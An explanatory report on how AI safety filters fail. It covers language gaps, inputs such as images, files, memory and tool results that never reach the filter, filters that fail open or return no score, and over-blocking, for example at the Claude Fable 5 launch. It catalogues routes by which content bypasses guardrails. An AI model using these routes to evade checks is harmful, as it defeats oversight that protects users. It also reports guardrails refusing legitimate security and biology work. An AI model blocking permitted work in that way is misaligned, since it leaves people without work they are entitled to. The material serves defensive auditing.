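*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) tested the main model's own refusals, not filters. The study is still useful here because it separates several reasons for failure that an average combines.

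A model might answer a harmful Swahili prompt because it is generally unsafe, because it handles Swahili badly, or because something about that one prompt changes in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues estimated these effects with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from a question's difficulty:

P(safe response) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the language's general difficulty is γ, and the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language is τ. The parameter α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

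For example, if α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0, the model responds safely in English 88% of the time. In a language with γ = 0.5, this rate falls to 82% for a typical prompt. If a prompt also has τ = 1, perhaps because its wording is ambiguous in that language, its rate falls to 62%.

Raising γ and lowering every τ by the same amount would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the data alone cannot separate the two. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and kept those prompts' τ values close to zero. They also assumed that most other τ values were small unless there was strong evidence otherwise in the data.

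The researchers wrote 315 prompts in each of ten languages and tested them on 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. Some configurations were the same model at different randomness settings. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, which produced about 1.9 million responses for GPT-5.2 to grade. On a sample of 300 responses, two human evaluators agreed with GPT-5.2's safe-or-unsafe verdicts 93% to 97% of the time.

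Less common languages were sometimes safer than English. Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe responses most often in English, including all 16 Grok configurations. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts explained little of this difference, since only 2.2% of Grok's responses showed it. On a second benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations were also least safe in English, though more of these were GPT models and fewer were Grok.

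The prompt-specific gaps were largest in the languages with the least data. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the prompts outside the group of 40 were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili than in English. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. The largest gaps were often in prompts about physical harms such as theft and weapons.

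Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations caused some of the extreme values. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Native speakers checked 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12.

A language's average unsafe rate predicted individual results barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53. The full model reached 0.94, or 0.89 without τ. A company could apply the same method to a filter's verdicts to find topics that the filter handles badly in just one language. It would need to add harmless prompts, because Zhang and colleagues took theirs from a collection of harmful ones. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, but the study counted refusals as safe even for those.

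### Arabic and Hebrew at Meta

Social media companies had the same problem earlier. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation during the May 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine. In September 2022, BSR reported that Meta had wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew and had left up more violating content in Hebrew than in Arabic, though both errors occurred in both languages.

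Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it proactively detected far more potentially violating content in Arabic. BSR attributed this difference largely to the lack of a Hebrew classifier and to policies based on legal obligations about designated terrorist organisations. It attributed Meta's failure to catch some Hebrew content largely to the same lack of a classifier and the recent loss of Hebrew-speaking moderators.

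BSR also suggested two possible causes for Meta to investigate. The Arabic classifiers might make more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and posts might have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. BSR could not determine the correct removal rates because no one had measured how common violating content was in each country.

A company can have a filter for a language without using it everywhere people use that language. Meta launched a Hebrew classifier in 2022, and Meta (2023) marked the recommendation to build one complete. But according to the Middle East Institute, Meta admitted internally soon after October 7, 2023, that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments because there was too little data.

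BSR had also asked Meta to assess whether a dialect-specific Arabic classifier was feasible and desirable. Meta marked this complete too, but it decided to add software that identifies dialects. In November 2024, it began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect, according to Meta (2025). In that final update, Meta counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented and one as in progress, with no further action on the other four. One of those four was to track how common hateful content is by the group it targets.

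Meta's entries on the classifiers and dialect routing give no error rates, so they don't show how much accuracy improved. In 2024, *Israel and Palestine*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, argued that Meta was still removing too much Palestinian content and too little hostile speech in Hebrew. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, internal documents had no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew. Meta responded that it had several ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including review by Hebrew speakers.

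### Translating everything into English first

A company could instead translate each message into English and use the filter it already has. CREST's tests offer some support for this. On IndicSafe, a collection of native texts in Indian languages, both versions of CREST scored about 3 F1 points higher when the texts were translated into English. PolyGuard-Qwen, a larger filter that doesn't support most of those languages, scored 91.4 on the translations, compared with 81.8 for the larger version of CREST on the originals.

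But the filter then depends on the translator. If "hot-wire a car" can become "warm a car" when translated from English, a similar error in translating into English could hide harmful text. Translation errors can also make harmless text look dangerous. Instagram's translator turned "Palestinian" in Arabic into "Palestinian terrorist" in English, as Ynetnews reported in *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. A filter applied to that translation might flag a harmless profile.

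A translator that is itself a safety-trained language model may refuse to translate a harmful message. When Astroware translated harmful prompts for its training data, the model typically refused 5% to 20% of them, depending on the language. A Swahili refusal once got past Astroware's checks and entered the data as a harmless prompt. In a live product, the filter might read the translator's refusal instead of the user's message and allow the harmful request.

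Translation also takes time and computation. The delay is worse for an output filter that checks an answer as the model writes it, because a translation system may need the end of a sentence to translate the beginning.

Translation therefore makes most sense where the translator is good and the filter is weak in the original language. A company could also check both versions and flag a message if either looks harmful. This would catch harm that shows in only one version, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, as with the chunks of a long document. In either design, the company has to test the translator and filter together.

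### What to measure before a launch

HaloGuard's smaller version had an average false-positive rate of 23.9% across all languages, slightly above its English rate of 22.1%, but it flagged more than 60% of harmless prompts in two languages. A company launching in Hindi needs separate false-positive and false-negative rates for Hindi, measured at the threshold it will use, because an F1 score could hide which error had grown.

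For Hindi, the company should separate messages in Hindi script from those in Latin letters and those mixed with English. For Arabic, it should separate the main dialects. Native speakers should write some of the test messages, both harmless and harmful, and check any translated ones. The company should also break down results by topic, since a filter may handle fraud well in a language but fail on weapons.

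The input and output filters need separate tests because they check different text, the first what customers type and the second what the main model writes. If the company retrains either filter to add the language, it also has to test that filter in English again, because Astroware's early mix of translated data reduced detection in English.

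## Which inputs never reach the filter after a feature is added?

A coverage gap is a kind of input, output or action that the filter does not receive or cannot read. If the shop lets customers upload photos and nobody connects the photos to the filter, even an accurate filter will miss every harmful photo. By contrast, a filter that handles Hindi poorly will miss only some harmful Hindi messages.

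Retraining a filter or moving its threshold can make it more accurate, but neither closes a coverage gap, because the filter's decision doesn't depend on material it never receives. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), Zhang, Guan and colleagues found that two text-only guard models passed all 300 image inputs, both harmful and harmless. The models' false-positive and detection rates on images were therefore both 0%.

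### One product, five new features

Suppose the shop starts with a text filter that checks what customers type and what the assistant writes back, then adds five features without changing the filter's connections.

| Feature | New material | What the original filter still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Image upload | A photo of a damaged parcel | The typed message, such as "Can I get a refund for this?" |
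| Voice | A recording of the customer | A transcript, if the product makes one and sends it to the filter; otherwise nothing |
| File attachments | A receipt or spreadsheet | The typed message, but not the file's contents |
| Memory | Notes from earlier conversations | The new message, but not the notes if the product adds them after the check |
| Third-party connector | Calls to a courier's system and the records it returns | The typed message and the final answer |

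In four of the five rows, the filter still receives some input and returns a verdict, so the company's records will list the request as checked. In the fifth row, voice, whether the filter receives anything depends on the design. If the main model takes audio directly and answers in speech, there may be no text for the input or output filter to read.

### What commercial filters leave out

Vendors change their limits often and rarely date their technical documentation, so the months below show when the documentation read as described.

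Image checks may be off until a developer turns them on. According to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* (July 2026), Bedrock Guardrails checks only text by default. With image checks on, it accepts PNG and JPEG files of up to 4 MB, at most 20 per request, and reads only the first 100 words of any text in an image. In some regions, it checks images for hate, insults, sexual content and violence, but not for misconduct or prompt attacks.

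According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* (October 2026), Google's filter service, Model Armor, checks one image per request and doesn't cover audio or video. Its standard screening calls also skip an image that arrives with text. The shop's customers would usually send a photo with a question, so this limit could leave most of their photos unchecked. Microsoft's exemption for audio models such as Whisper still applied in June 2026, but if the shop sends Whisper's transcript to a text model, the filter can check the transcript there.

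Whether a file is screened depends on its format and on how the app connects to the filter. Model Armor can read PDFs, Word documents and spreadsheets, but not the images inside them, so it may find little to check in a scanned receipt. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (October 2026), the built-in connection between Model Armor and Google's platform for running Gemini models doesn't screen documents, so developers who want them screened have to call Model Armor directly.

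Inputs in a supported format can still exceed a filter's length limit. In August 2026, Google Cloud gave a limit of 10,000 tokens for Model Armor's checks on harmful content and prompt attacks, while another version of its limits page gives 65,536. If a filter finds nothing in a text that is over its limit, it reports that it skipped the check, not that it found no match. A product that treats everything except a match as clean would record the skipped text as safe. Retrieved text could push ordinary questions over the limit.

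Whether a filter checks memory notes depends on where the product puts them. Model Armor checks each prompt and response separately, without the conversation's history. In Bedrock's Converse API, an interface for sending conversations to a model, the guardrail skips untagged notes if the developer has tagged any other part of the messages. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* (November 2026) is inconsistent about the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. One table lists system prompts among the checked text, but according to a later passage, the guardrail ignores an untagged system prompt. A shop that stores its memory notes in the system prompt would have to test whether the guardrail checks them.

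The connector exposes the largest gap in that interface. The guardrail doesn't check tool results, tool descriptions or the values the model puts in its tool calls. A filter's accuracy on tool outputs matters only if the filter receives them.

Microsoft's tool checks work only for agents built with its own agent service, and only if the developer includes the checks in the guardrail. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its underlying model. If a developer assigns the agent a guardrail, it completely replaces the inherited one, so any check the developer forgets to copy is lost. Microsoft lists eight kinds of tools that support the checks, including its search services and tools described in the OpenAPI format. A developer can configure the checks for other tools, but they will have no effect.

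Finally, a filter may receive text in a language it doesn't support. AWS warns in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (June 2026) that guardrails "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported." The standard tier's content filters support about 80 languages, but the classic tier's support only English, French and Spanish. Support also differs between parts of the same guardrail. In the standard tier, AWS lists Hindi in Latin letters ("mera order kahan hai?") as supported by the filter that blocks topics chosen by the developer, but not by the filters for harmful content.

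### When the filter returns no score

Some filters receive an input but return nothing the product can use. This can happen when a team replaces an ordinary language model with a reasoning model and keeps the same limit on reply length. A limit of 16 tokens is enough for an ordinary model that replies with a single numeric score. A reasoning model first works through the problem in hidden text, which counts toward the limit, so it may use all 16 tokens before it writes a score.

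In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rate the risk of 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts from 0 to 1. A 16-token limit left the models no room to answer, and each returned 0 valid scores out of 100. With a 500-token limit, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores, which perfectly separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

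Leong also tested o3 on simple harmless prompts at many limits and fitted a curve to the results:

share of prompts that get a valid score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.173 × (T − 46)))

Here T is the limit in tokens. At 46 tokens, half of the prompts get a score. The 0.173 sets how steep the curve is:

| Token limit | Harmless prompts that get a valid score |
|---:|---:|
| 26 | 3% |
| 36 | 15% |
| 46 | 50% |
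| 59 | 90% |

A company that cut the limit from 59 tokens to 36 to save money would therefore lose most of its scores. The exact numbers apply only to o3 at low reasoning effort with Leong's instructions, and longer or harder inputs may need more tokens.

The effect on users depends on how the product reads an empty reply. Leong's software read it as 1.0, the highest risk. In an earlier screening with the 16-token limit, 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous, and Leong at first blamed their safety training. When Leong retested nine of the 12 with a limit of at least 200 tokens, their scores for harmless prompts averaged 0. Software that read an empty reply as 0 would instead pass every prompt that got one. Leong raises that case as a hypothetical, and it isn't known how many products work that way.

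### Why dashboards miss these gaps

Dashboards usually count what a filter flags, so they don't show inputs that never reach it. Honest users don't complain about these inputs either, because the filter can't wrongly block a photo it didn't receive.

The product in the earlier example receives one million text requests, and its filter has a 1% false-positive rate and a 90% detection rate. If image upload adds 250,000 requests whose relevant content is entirely in the photo, the text filter flags none of them, even if harm is just as common among them.

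| | Before image upload | After image upload |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Flags | 10,089 | 10,089 |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Harmful requests caught | 90 of 100 | 90 of 125 |

The false-positive rate appears to have improved, but the detection rate has fallen from 90% to 72%. The company can't see this drop unless someone labels a sample of the photos.

Counting all of the product's refusals can hide the gap too, because the main model may refuse some harmful photos on its own. A company should therefore count the filter's blocks separately. If the filter replaces the answer with a fixed message, the company can easily do this by searching for that message.

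Even the records of individual requests may not show whether the filter checked them. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a company that makes testing software, notes that responses through Google's built-in connection don't include detailed results for each filter. A request that Model Armor cleared and one that it never checked can therefore look the same in the response, so developers have to check separate logs.

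### Finding the gaps

The first step is to list every route by which material enters the main model, leaves it or triggers an action. For each route, the company records which filter receives the material, in what form, up to what size and in which languages, and what happens to material outside those limits.

The inventory has to cover technical connections as well as visible features. AWS's bedrock-mantle endpoint (an address where programs reach its models) doesn't support guardrails, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, offers a content filter for messages between agents, but the filter lets messages through unchecked if they use gRPC, a common way for programs to communicate. An engineer could switch to either route without changing anything that users see.

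The second step is to send test requests that the filter should block down each path. These requests can be harmless. In an AWS tutorial, developers build a guardrail that blocks requests for heavy metal songs, and a company could use a similar topic. It would put the forbidden request in a typed message, a photo, a PDF, a voice recording, a memory note and a connector's record, then see which ones the filter stops.

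Some details make this test more reliable:

- The company should run it through the real product. Model Armor reads a PDF that a developer sends to it directly but not one that arrives through the built-in Gemini connection, so testing the filter alone would miss that gap.
- Each path also needs an ordinary item that the filter should clear. Leong's software would have passed a test made only of forbidden items, because it treated every empty reply as dangerous.
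- The test should include long inputs with the forbidden request near the end, since some filters stop reading partway through.
- Each part of the filter needs its own test item, because a list of banned words may cover different paths and languages from a guard model.

If the filter logs a test item but the user still gets an answer, the filter may not be set to block. For example, Google's standard command for turning on Model Armor for all of a project's Gemini calls starts Model Armor in a log-only mode.

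Test items show whether a path worked on the day of the test. To catch later failures, the company can compare, for each path, the number of items the product processed with the number the filter checked. If the product handled 50,000 photos last week and the filter checked none, the gap is obvious. A single total for all paths could hide it, because 50,000 unchecked photos among 5 million requests would still leave coverage at 99%.

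The product has to count the items it processes, since a filter can't count what it never receives. The count of checked items should exclude those whose checks were skipped or failed. Bedrock can report the number of characters it checked and the total. In one of AWS's examples, it checked 39 of 72 characters because the developer had tagged the user's request but not the 33-character instruction before it. Google doesn't charge for data that Model Armor skips, so an unexpectedly low bill may also indicate that data is being skipped.

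Counts can't replace test items. A message in an unsupported language counts as checked even if the filter understood none of it.

### Blocking or passing when there is no score

When a safety check fails, some vendors' systems let the request through and others block it. In October 2026, Google Cloud's Gemini platform continued without screening if Model Armor had an error, was unreachable or wasn't available in the region. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* (April 2026), a request also goes through unfiltered if Microsoft's filter is down or too slow. The product still receives the usual success code, so a developer has to check the filter's results for an error message. WSO2's gateway software, which can call Bedrock's guardrail on a product's behalf, blocks the request if that call fails, unless the developer changes a setting.

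When filter checks fail rarely and at random, it makes little difference to error rates whether the product blocks the unchecked items or lets them through. If 0.1% of checks fail, blocking those items adds about 0.1 percentage points to the false-positive rate, and passing them adds about the same to the false-negative rate. During a long outage, however, blocking shuts down the whole product.

The choice between blocking and passing unscored inputs also matters much more if the failures all affect one kind of input. If the filter never returns a score for documents above a certain length, blocking them stops every harmless long document, and passing them lets every harmful one through. Harmful inputs may be less likely to get a score. In Leong's retest with at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini returned no valid score for any of the 10 harmful prompts, so a product that passed unscored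 inputs would have sent all 10 to the main model.

A company can often avoid both options by rerunning the check with a higher token limit or sending the item to a second filter. If there is still no score, the decision can depend on what the request would do. The shop might let the assistant look up a delivery date but hold a refund until a person has reviewed it. If the filter can't read a certain type of file, the shop can refuse the upload and list the formats it accepts. The product should always record that the score is missing, because a default of 0 or 1 would later look like a real score.

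## How large are false-positive spikes in deployed products?

The best-documented case is the June 2026 launch of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said that its filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions, but in an outside test they blocked 36% of a set of harmless exam questions, including every high-school biology question. Anthropic had deliberately made these filters cautious, so the launch mainly shows the effect of a stricter filter. The clearest evidence about changed inputs comes from smaller studies that ran one filter on several kinds of text.

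### Separating the possible causes

False alarms can increase because of a more cautious threshold, a new blocking policy, different inputs or a software fault. Several of these can happen in the same week. If a company has kept its old filter and a sample of its old harmless traffic, it can run the old and current filters on both the old sample and current traffic to help separate the effects of filter changes from those of different inputs.

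Take the earlier example of a company that launches a coding agent, and suppose it also lowers its threshold from 2.326 to 1.826. The false-positive rates would be:

| | Old traffic | Traffic with the coding agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old threshold | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| New threshold | 3.4% | 5.4% |

The false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 5.4%, an increase of 4.4 percentage points. The new traffic alone would have added 1.1 points and the new threshold alone 2.4. The other 0.9 comes from combining them, because the lower threshold causes more false positives on the coding agent's unusual text. Someone who saw only the total increase could attribute it to either change.

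Each cause also leaves other traces:

| Cause | Old items run through the current product | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious threshold | Same scores, more flags | A changed setting |
| New policy | More flags, mostly on one topic | Reviewers who apply the new rules agree with many of the flags |
| Different inputs | Same scores, same flags | New flags mostly on one surface, type of document or group of users |
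| Software fault | Scores missing or all alike | Flags that start with a software release and stop when engineers undo it |

In November 2025, an internal data change at Cloudflare, a company that screens web traffic, triggered a software fault that gave every visitor to some customers' sites a bot score of zero. Low scores indicate likely bots, so rules that blocked bots would have blocked people too. Neither the visitors nor anyone's policy had changed. A histogram of the scores would have shown the fault immediately.

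People outside the company rarely have old scores or the old filter, but they can send the same questions on different days, or to two different models, and compare the results.

### What Anthropic changed for Fable 5

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations because it is good at cyberattacks. Anthropic's launch announcement of June 9 describes filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a filter fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the request instead, and the user got a notice.

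Anthropic made both the threshold and the policy stricter than before. It said its conservatively tuned filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but now rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the extra caution a "safety margin", meaning a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. For cybersecurity, this margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

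This makes "false positive" ambiguous. Under the launch policy, a filter that rerouted a biology student's homework was working as Anthropic intended. The student would call it a mistake, and Anthropic later described such cases as false positives. To know whether its filter has become less accurate, a company has to specify which rules it is using to label the items.

The figure of under 5% is the share of sessions in which a filter fired at least once, correctly or not, so it isn't a false-positive rate either. Since a session can contain many requests, the rate per request could be far lower. If every session had 20 requests and the flags were independent, flagging 0.26% of requests would affect about 5% of sessions.

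### One launch, several rates

Outside testers got much higher figures:

| Measured by | What they counted | Share rerouted or refused |
|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic | Sessions with at least one flag | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a set of ten tests | About 8% |
| An unsigned online study | Harmless exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

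*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the figures from Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, two firms that test AI models. Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions.

The unsigned study *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. The filter blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The filter blocked none of the 60 questions in high-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security.

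Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions when the study sent them through the same program. Because the questions were identical, a change in inputs can't explain the difference. However, this comparison can't separate the effect of the threshold from that of the policy.

The study emphasises that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology, the more dangerous subject. That difference is only four questions and could easily be due to chance (two-sided exact test, p ≈ 0.10). The gap between these two subjects and mathematics is much too large to be due to chance.

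The 36% depends heavily on the choice of subjects. In the four subjects where the filter blocked anything, it blocked 43 of 60 questions, or 72%. If 5% of Fable's sessions consisted of one question from these four subjects, and nothing else triggered the filter, about 3.6% of sessions would be rerouted. So Anthropic's figure and the study's figure could both be right. The study's figure would matter much more to a biology tutoring service.

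The filter's treatment of cybersecurity is less clear. It blocked none of the computer security exam questions, but Vals AI reported refusals on almost all of its own cybersecurity questions. One possible explanation, which the study suggests but didn't test, is that the filter reacts mainly to requests for working code or practical operations, while the exam asks about concepts.

### The greeting that triggered a filter

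The strangest complaint may be the best candidate for a problem caused by the filter's inputs. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that Fable switched to Opus at the start of essentially every session that Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling researcher, ran in the coding agent Claude Code. In one session, he had typed only "hello!".

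Famulare's message was only a small part of what the filter checked, because Claude Code also sends standing instructions and descriptions of the user's tools with each request. According to Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, Famulare concluded that this fixed text was triggering the filter. His connected data sources had names such as "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections", which a sensitive biology filter might well flag.

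Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* supports part of this explanation. It warns that the filters check everything the model reads, including memory, connectors, search results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The exam study, which also used Claude Code, is consistent with this explanation too. Of its 120 questions, 77 passed, so the program's standard instructions alone can't have been enough to trigger the filter in that setup.

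Famulare could test the explanation by sending "hello!" with all the connectors removed, then adding them back one at a time. He could also rename the suspicious connector. Even if the name turned out to be the cause, the filter's strictness would have contributed, because a more lenient filter might have allowed the same name.

Other users reported that the filter flagged the word "cancer", a request to edit a security architect's résumé, and work on software for managing laboratories. These reports don't show whether the filter reacted to the request itself or to something else in the conversation. Several flags can also come from one request. According to Anthropic's help page, a user who switches back to Fable may trigger the filter again because the original request is still in the conversation.

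### How the rates changed afterwards

Fable's filters changed several times over the following months, sometimes within days. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch and being switched to Opus. Later that week, Fable answered the same question normally. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had adjusted the filter, although one question sent twice is weak evidence.

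The US government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos on June 12, after Amazon researchers found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models. When Fable returned on July 1, it had a new cybersecurity filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the filter would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Programmers who came back to the same work in July could therefore have seen more interruptions because of the new filter.

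By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic trains these filters from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what to allow and block. A language model writes example requests and answers that fit the rules, and the filter learns from them. For this update, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, created new training data and retrained the filter. Fable could then answer more questions about symptoms and lab results, but it still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model.

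Anthropic describes the 85% figure in two ways. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, which launched the next version of the model, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second group is narrower, so the percentages for the two groups could differ, and neither description includes the underlying counts.

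The launch of Fable 5.1 also reduced cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session by about 60% compared with the earlier filters. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the size of that part, so it's unclear how much, if at all, the filter got better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

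According to Anthropic's help page, the company's false-positive rates by September were lowest in biology, distillation and AI development. This was a change for biology, where the filter had originally blocked almost everything. The lower rates in these areas also imply that cybersecurity had become the weaker area.

### Security teams with real attack data

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked requests that contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. They then used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers.

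Fortune (2026) later reported that the commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they had refused "a large part" of the work. Neither account gives the number of requests or refusals, or establishes whether a separate filter blocked the requests or the main models refused them.

A change in inputs is a plausible explanation. Hugging Face already used language models to sort security alerts, which had helped it discover the break-in. The problem arose when staff submitted the attacker's own commands, which resemble a request for help with an attack. Detectors made a related mistake on harmless tool outputs in Liu's tests. But Hugging Face hasn't said whether the same models handled both the alerts and the commands. Fable's stricter cybersecurity filter is another possible cause, since Fable had received it only about two weeks earlier. Running the same records through Fable's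 June filter would help separate the two causes.

In August, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an essay about the "safety penalty", its name for the time defenders lose when guardrails block legitimate work. Talos relies mainly on the Hugging Face case and gives no refusal counts of its own. It says the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. Hugging Face mentions no delay in its disclosure and says AI let the team finish in hours what would usually take days. Both could be true, since a team can lose an hour on refusals and still finish quickly. Talos advises security teams to audit their own refusal rates, which would supply the missing evidence.

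Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models' guardrails increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Opus 4.6 has no filter that blocks cybersecurity requests. If Krell's requests have stayed much the same, he got more refusals because he tried newer models with stricter safeguards.

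### The same filter on harder chemistry

Tests on fixed sets of questions can isolate the effect of inputs much better. Sharma and colleagues' filters flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both sets contain harmless exam questions and the filters were the same, so the 17-fold difference must come from the questions. A company that first served school pupils and then opened its product to research chemists could see a large increase in false alarms without changing its filters.

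Larger classifiers did better on these questions, so a more capable filter can reduce the problem. Clearer rules may help too. The paper's example constitution lists "explaining high-school chemistry" as harmless, and Sharma and colleagues call such lists of permitted topics essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

On Anthropic's ordinary traffic, an improved version of the filters raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues reported refusal rates below 0.1% for later versions. But these rates cover all users, so they are a poor measure of how often the filters flag chemists' requests. If 1 request in 1,000 resembled a GPQA chemistry question, flagging 26% of such requests would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate.

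### A self-harm detector that met a chatbot

A filter can seem to raise far more false alarms in a new product even as its false-positive rate falls. This happened to a self-harm detector at IBM. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes the detector as almost unusable after deployment because of false refusals.

The detector was trained on Reddit posts, with self-harm examples from a forum called SuicideWatch and harmless examples from a forum for teenagers. It did well on other posts from the same forums. Zhang and Ren then ran it on questions, background text and answers from an AI platform, and on 20,000 items from a chatbot's logs. Five people had labelled these items, and the study included only those on which all five agreed.

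Zhang and Ren had two hypotheses about why performance dropped. Language models may write differently from people, and people may use chatbots for far more topics than the two forums covered. The table shows results for the original detector and two retrained versions.

| Detector and text | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Flags that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, Reddit posts | 1.77% | 3.97% | 98.1% |
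| Original, machine paraphrases of those posts | 1.87% | 30.15% | 97.3% |
| Original, platform background text | 0.87% | 100% | 0% |
| Original, platform questions | 0.62% | 87.5% | 2.6% |
| Original, platform answers | 1.15% | 37.5% | 12.7% |
| Original, chatbot logs | 0.37% | 64.04% | 30.2% |
| Retrained with three classes, chatbot logs | 0.09% | 6.74% | 82.2% |
| Retrained with two classes, chatbot logs | 0.14% | 4.49% | 75.2% |

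The false-positive rate was lower on all four kinds of deployment data than on the Reddit posts. The flags became unreliable because self-harm was so rare. About half of the Reddit test posts were about self-harm, compared with only 89 of the 20,000 items in the logs, a figure calculated from the percentages. The original detector caught 32 of the 89 and raised 74 false alarms. Staff reviewing its flags would have found most of them wrong and could easily have concluded that the detector was flagging harmless text more often than before.

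More seriously, the detector caught 96% of the self-harm posts on Reddit but only 36% of the self-harm items in the logs. Some of the other figures are based on very few items. For example, the 87.5% for platform questions appears to be 7 misses out of 8.

To test the first hypothesis, Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. The detector then missed 30% of the self-harm posts instead of 4%, while false alarms hardly changed. In a separate check, more than 98% of the paraphrases scored above 0.8 for similarity in meaning to the original posts. That score may overstate the similarity, because one of the study's example paraphrases leaves out several sentences of the original post. Some paraphrases may therefore have lost details the detector needed.

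To test the second, they collected harmless log items that the detector had wrongly flagged and added them to its training data as a third, "neutral" class. On the logs, this version caught 83 of the 89 self-harm items and raised 18 false alarms. A version that used only the neutral items as its harmless examples caught 85 and raised 28 false alarms.

Retraining clearly helped, but we can't tell from this which hypothesis was right, because the added examples covered new topics and also came from chatbot logs that included machine-written text. The benchmark came from the same logs, so the improvement would probably be smaller in another product. A cleaner test would retrain one detector on human-written text about many topics and another on machine-written text about the original two.

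### Why complaints cannot give a rate

Public complaints about Fable came within hours of its launch, and some gave useful details. But their number depends on much more than the filter:

complaints = users × harmless requests per user × false-positive rate × share of false alarms that people report

Claburn, writing in the technology news site The Register, gives an estimate of 18 to 30 million users for Anthropic's products. With that many users, very different false-positive rates can produce the same number of complaints. Suppose 20 million people each send one harmless request. There will be 200 complaints if the false-positive rate is 0.1% and people report 1 false alarm in 100, or if the rate is 1% and they report 1 in 1,000. Anthropic didn't immediately respond when The Register asked it to quantify the refusals.

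The share of false positives that people report can change quickly. News coverage prompts others to post their own examples, and several people may post the same one. A blocked programmer who already has an account on a bug tracker may be more likely to file a report than someone with a question about a rash. The product's design also affects reporting, because a user who gets a decent answer from Opus has less reason to complain than one who gets an error message.

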